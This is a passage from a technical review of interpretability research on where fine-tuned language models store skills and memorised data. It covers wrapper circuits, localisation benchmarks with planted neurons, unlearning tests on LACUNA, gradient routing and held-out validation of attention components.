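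Two other tests supported the same conclusion. A linear probe could usually recover the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's residual stream. In the second test, the model learned several codes for the same counting task, and fine-tuning used only one. The model could no longer count "a" when the prompt used that code, but it still counted perfectly with the other codes, provided "b" had been common enough in pre-training.

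### How fast a lost ability returns

If an ability is still there, a little training should bring it back. Jain and colleagues trained the fine-tuned grammar models to count "a" again. Models that had practised counting "b" in pre-training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had hardly practised it took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count "b" but not "a" needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The evidence that the ability survived is therefore strong for the models that had practised counting "b", but more modest for those that had hardly practised it.

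They also tried this with a 91-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists, partly by training it on stories that had no twist despite an instruction to include one. After this, 12% of its stories had a twist. Training it for 30 steps on stories with twists raised this to 56%, while the same training raised a model that had never seen twists in pre-training from 12% to 31%. Nearly all the percentages they report are multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. The models' prediction error is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison model never reached.

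Fine-tuning did sometimes damage the old mechanism. When the learning rate for the compiled counter was 0.1, the attention pattern for counting "a" broke down, and further training at a low rate didn't restore it. Another compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first block and reading off the right one in its last. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find a letter of a different rank:

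| Learning rate | Accuracy on the new rank |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.1% |
| 0.001 | 28.5% |
| 0.01 | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% |

At the lowest rate, training changed the reading step and left the sorting intact. The higher rates all distorted the sorting. The model did well again at the highest rate, presumably because it had learned the task in a new way. Training on the same task can therefore slightly modify the old mechanism or replace it, depending on the rate.

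The wrapper result fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning strengthened a circuit Llama-7B already had. The experiment is only partly a test with a known answer, though, because the researchers knew where the compiled model's original mechanism was but had to search for what fine-tuning had added.

### A sentence planted in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested whether localisation methods could find neurons that had been trained to memorise a sentence. They used 156 sentences that their models had not seen, each defining something that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then scored each localisation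 method by the share of these neurons it found.

In a second test, the researchers used passages that models had memorised in pre-training, such as famous quotations, licence texts and mailing addresses. Nobody knows where a model stores these passages, so the researchers switched off the neurons each method identified for a passage and checked whether the model could no longer reproduce it but could still reproduce the others.

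They compared five methods. Activations picks the neurons that contribute the largest vectors to the residual stream. Integrated Gradients adds up the effect of raising each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time. Slimming and Hard Concrete learn a mask over all the neurons at once, looking for a small set that still lets the model recite the passage. Hard Concrete also pushes the mask's entries towards 0 or 1. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

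| Method | Found when 1% of neurons planted | Found when 0.1% planted | Accuracy lost on chosen passage | Accuracy lost on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7% | 47.5% | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming | 19.3% | 35.4% | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zero-Out | 4.1% | 14.3% | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.3% | 13.8% | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activations | 2.1% | 7.5% | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random neurons | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

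In the first two columns, each method selected as many neurons as the researchers had planted. The last two columns give the percentage-point drop in correctly predicted tokens after switching off 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

All five methods beat random guessing, and the two that learn a mask did best, which is encouraging for mask searches in general. Chang and colleagues think the learned masks do better because they consider many neurons together, while the other methods score each one separately. A neuron looks unimportant when switched off alone if another neuron can take over its role, as in the example of the two rocks.

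The best method missed more than half of the planted neurons in GPT-2 XL. When it was allowed to select five times as many neurons as were planted, it found 68% of the planted ones in that model and 87% in Pythia 2.8B. Some of the misses may not be real errors. Training could use every planted neuron but may not have needed them all, so a method would be penalized for correctly leaving out the unused ones. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, and scores rose when they planted information in fewer neurons.

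The neurons they found were also not specific to one passage. Switching off the neurons for one mailing address damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the neurons Hard Concrete found lowered the score on the chosen passage by 57.7 points and on the other passages by 14.7. Either the method is imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages, and this test doesn't show which. If the model does share neurons this way, no method could find neurons that belong to one passage alone.

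The planting test can't show how well grafting locates a skill. Training froze every weight outside the planted set, so anyone with the original model could find the planted weights by checking which ones had changed. The test is difficult only for methods that use the fine-tuned model without the original.

### Personal data in scattered weights

*LACUNA* describes a version of the planting test that avoids this problem. The researchers took the profiles of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset and divided them into six groups. Each group's data could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights in a model with 1 or 7 billion parameters. Ordinary text in the same training run could change every weight, so a list of changed weights no longer reveals where the profiles are stored.

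They then applied methods meant to make the model forget three of the groups, and checked whether the methods had mostly changed the weights assigned to those groups. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from those assigned to the groups shows more sign of being targeted than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A method given the true locations scored 0.915, but a high score was almost guaranteed because it could change only those weights.

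SimNPO was nearly as good as the informed method at making the model stop giving the addresses. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that editing an answer doesn't require changing the place where the model stores it. Knowing the place did help the forgetting of email addresses last. After further training on other people's details, the informed method's model revealed the fewest forgotten addresses. For the numerical data, SimNPO held up as well as the informed method.

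These scores are weaker evidence about methods that look for a location before editing. AlphaEdit, one such method in the comparison, usually chooses its layers by causal tracing, but here the researchers used layers recommended in earlier work. The planted weights were also scattered at random across nearly the whole model, so no choice of layers could have matched them well. Ordinary training may store facts in a more orderly way, and a method designed to find whole layers or neurons could do better there.

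### Training that decides the location

One can also choose the location as part of a model's training and make use of it afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. Training works out how to change each weight by sending gradients backwards through the network. Gradient routing blocks some of them, depending on the text:

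a(passed on) = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

Here a is an activation, and stop(a) has the same value but blocks the gradient. The value passed on is always a, so the model's predictions don't change. With m = 1, the gradient passes as usual. With m = 0, no gradient from this text flows back through a to the weights that produced it.

In Cloud and colleagues' simplest test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redrew them. They sent the gradients for digits 0 to 4 through the first 16 numbers and those for 5 to 9 through the other 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a new network to redraw every digit from the second 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it drew almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. This test is demanding because a network that learns to compress only one set of digits can normally compress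 the other set well too.

They also trained a 303-million-parameter language model so that, whenever the next word was "California", layers 6 to 18 could learn only through the first number in the residual stream. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted learning in this way for any of these words. They use the term absorption for this tendency of related learning to go to a region that has started to specialise in something.

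Absorption helps remove abilities when the labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to a 28-million-parameter story model, trained it so that stories mentioning forests or trees mostly changed those neurons, and then deleted them. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed the ability better than leaving the labelled stories out of training, presumably because the extra neurons had also absorbed much of what the model learned from the unlabelled ones. Deleting the neurons did some damage to the rest of the model, which they corrected with a few steps of training on other stories. They also applied the method to a 700-million-parameter model.

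*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces a variant called selective gradient masking. Blocking the gradient at an activation also cuts off the earlier layers that feed it. The variant masks the parameters' gradients instead, so gradients still pass through the whole network, but the text to be isolated updates only the parameters reserved for it. This did less harm to the rest of the model and kept more of the isolated knowledge out of the other parameters.

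The researchers tested whether selective gradient masking could remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained some models without the biology articles and others, under stricter filtering, without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same prediction error on general text, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either kind of filtering did. It also achieved a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping related knowledge, which strict filtering also removes.

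These methods show how much a skill's location depends on training. Researchers can use the same text to teach a model the same thing in whichever part they pick for convenience, and related knowledge will be stored there too. The methods don't find where an ordinary model stores a skill, because researchers have to decide what to isolate, label at least some examples of it, and control the training.

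### Components chosen on some tasks and tested on others

When the location of a skill isn't known in advance, researchers can at least check that the part they located also matters on examples they didn't use to find it. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) did this with Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and picks one of several options, each with a name and a description. When they paired each name with another option's description, a fine-tuned Laya chose the option with the right name 58.8% of the time and the one with the right description 33.1% of the time.

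They looked for the cause using questions about company departments and article topics, then tested what they found on questions about hardware failures and sentiment. Laya puts a marker token before each option and scores the option from that marker. They blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28:

| Model followed the name | Questions used for the search | Held-out questions |
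|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.8% | 75.0% |
| Attention to names blocked | 13.1% | 19.4% |
| Attention to descriptions blocked | 81.9% | 90.6% |

Accuracy with the names in their proper places stayed at about 90%, so blocking the names didn't simply break the model. The location held up well on new questions, but the evidence for individual heads was weaker. Disabling the ten heads that had seemed most important reduced name-following on held-out questions only from 75.0% to 66.9%, while disabling ten random heads reduced it to 73.6% on average.

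The search hadn't used the held-out questions, but this model had been fine-tuned on all four sets of options. Khan and colleagues also trained a model without the two held-out sets. Blocking the same attention in that model reduced its name-following from 64.4% to 17.5% over all four sets, so the finding doesn't depend on fine-tuning with the held-out options.

They also wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, and 9 of the 12 failed. They expected the model to read names in the first third of its layers and ten heads to account for at least half of the effect. If they had looked only for evidence of what they expected, they could have settled on the wrong layers.

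Another version of Laya is a more realistic example of something like a wrapper. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples with scrambled names, after which it followed the name on only 11.2% of their test questions. When they blocked its attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the share rose to 55.9%. The model could still use the names, and training had mostly taught it to give the descriptions more weight.

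They then grafted parts of this version into the ordinary fine-tuned one. Copying everything reduced name-following on the held-out questions from 75.0% to 14.4%. Copying only the first 14 layers achieved 66% of that reduction, and copying only the last 14 achieved 65%, so either half was enough for most of the improvement. In the pair of models trained without the held-out options, the shares were 21% and 45%, so the two halves together did more than the sum of their separate effects. Khan and colleagues rightly decline to say where the improvement is located.

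### From planted skills to ordinary fine-tuning

A method that can't find a skill in a known location deserves little trust in other models, as long as the test suits what the method was built to find. Success is weaker evidence about other models, because planting a skill usually makes it easier to locate. When training can change only a few weights, it moves them much further than it otherwise would, as in Xu and Zhang's experiments with random masks. In GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete's score fell from 47.5% to 29.7% when Chang and colleagues spread the planted sentence over ten times as many neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning can spread a skill over the whole model, so scores would probably be even lower there.

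The wrapper result should carry over best to fine-tuning that changes how a model uses what it already knows, such as training it to refuse requests or answer in a certain style. Such training usually uses low learning rates, and the model already has plenty of relevant abilities. The result is a poorer guide to fine-tuning that teaches new facts. A model can't work out the cast of an invented film by adjusting an old ability, so training has to store the names somewhere. Jain and colleagues also built the shortcut into their data, and real tasks may not offer such an easy way to reuse an old skill.

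None of these experiments tests the grafting search on a skill whose location is known. Jain and colleagues mention grafting single weights in their compiled counter, but the results they discuss are for pruning. Khan and colleagues grafted whole blocks of layers and studied a behaviour that nobody had planted. Chang and colleagues point out that earlier work on finding subnetworks, including Panigrahi and colleagues' work, judged a region by how well the model did on a task, which doesn't show whether the region is the right one.

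The models built for *LACUNA* would suit such a test. One could run the mask search on one group's data and count how many of the chosen parameters belong to that group's 5%. One could also copy all of the group's parameters onto the original model. If the model still couldn't give the personal details, the planted weights must depend on changes that training on ordinary text made to other parameters, and knowing exactly where training stored the data would not be enough to move it.
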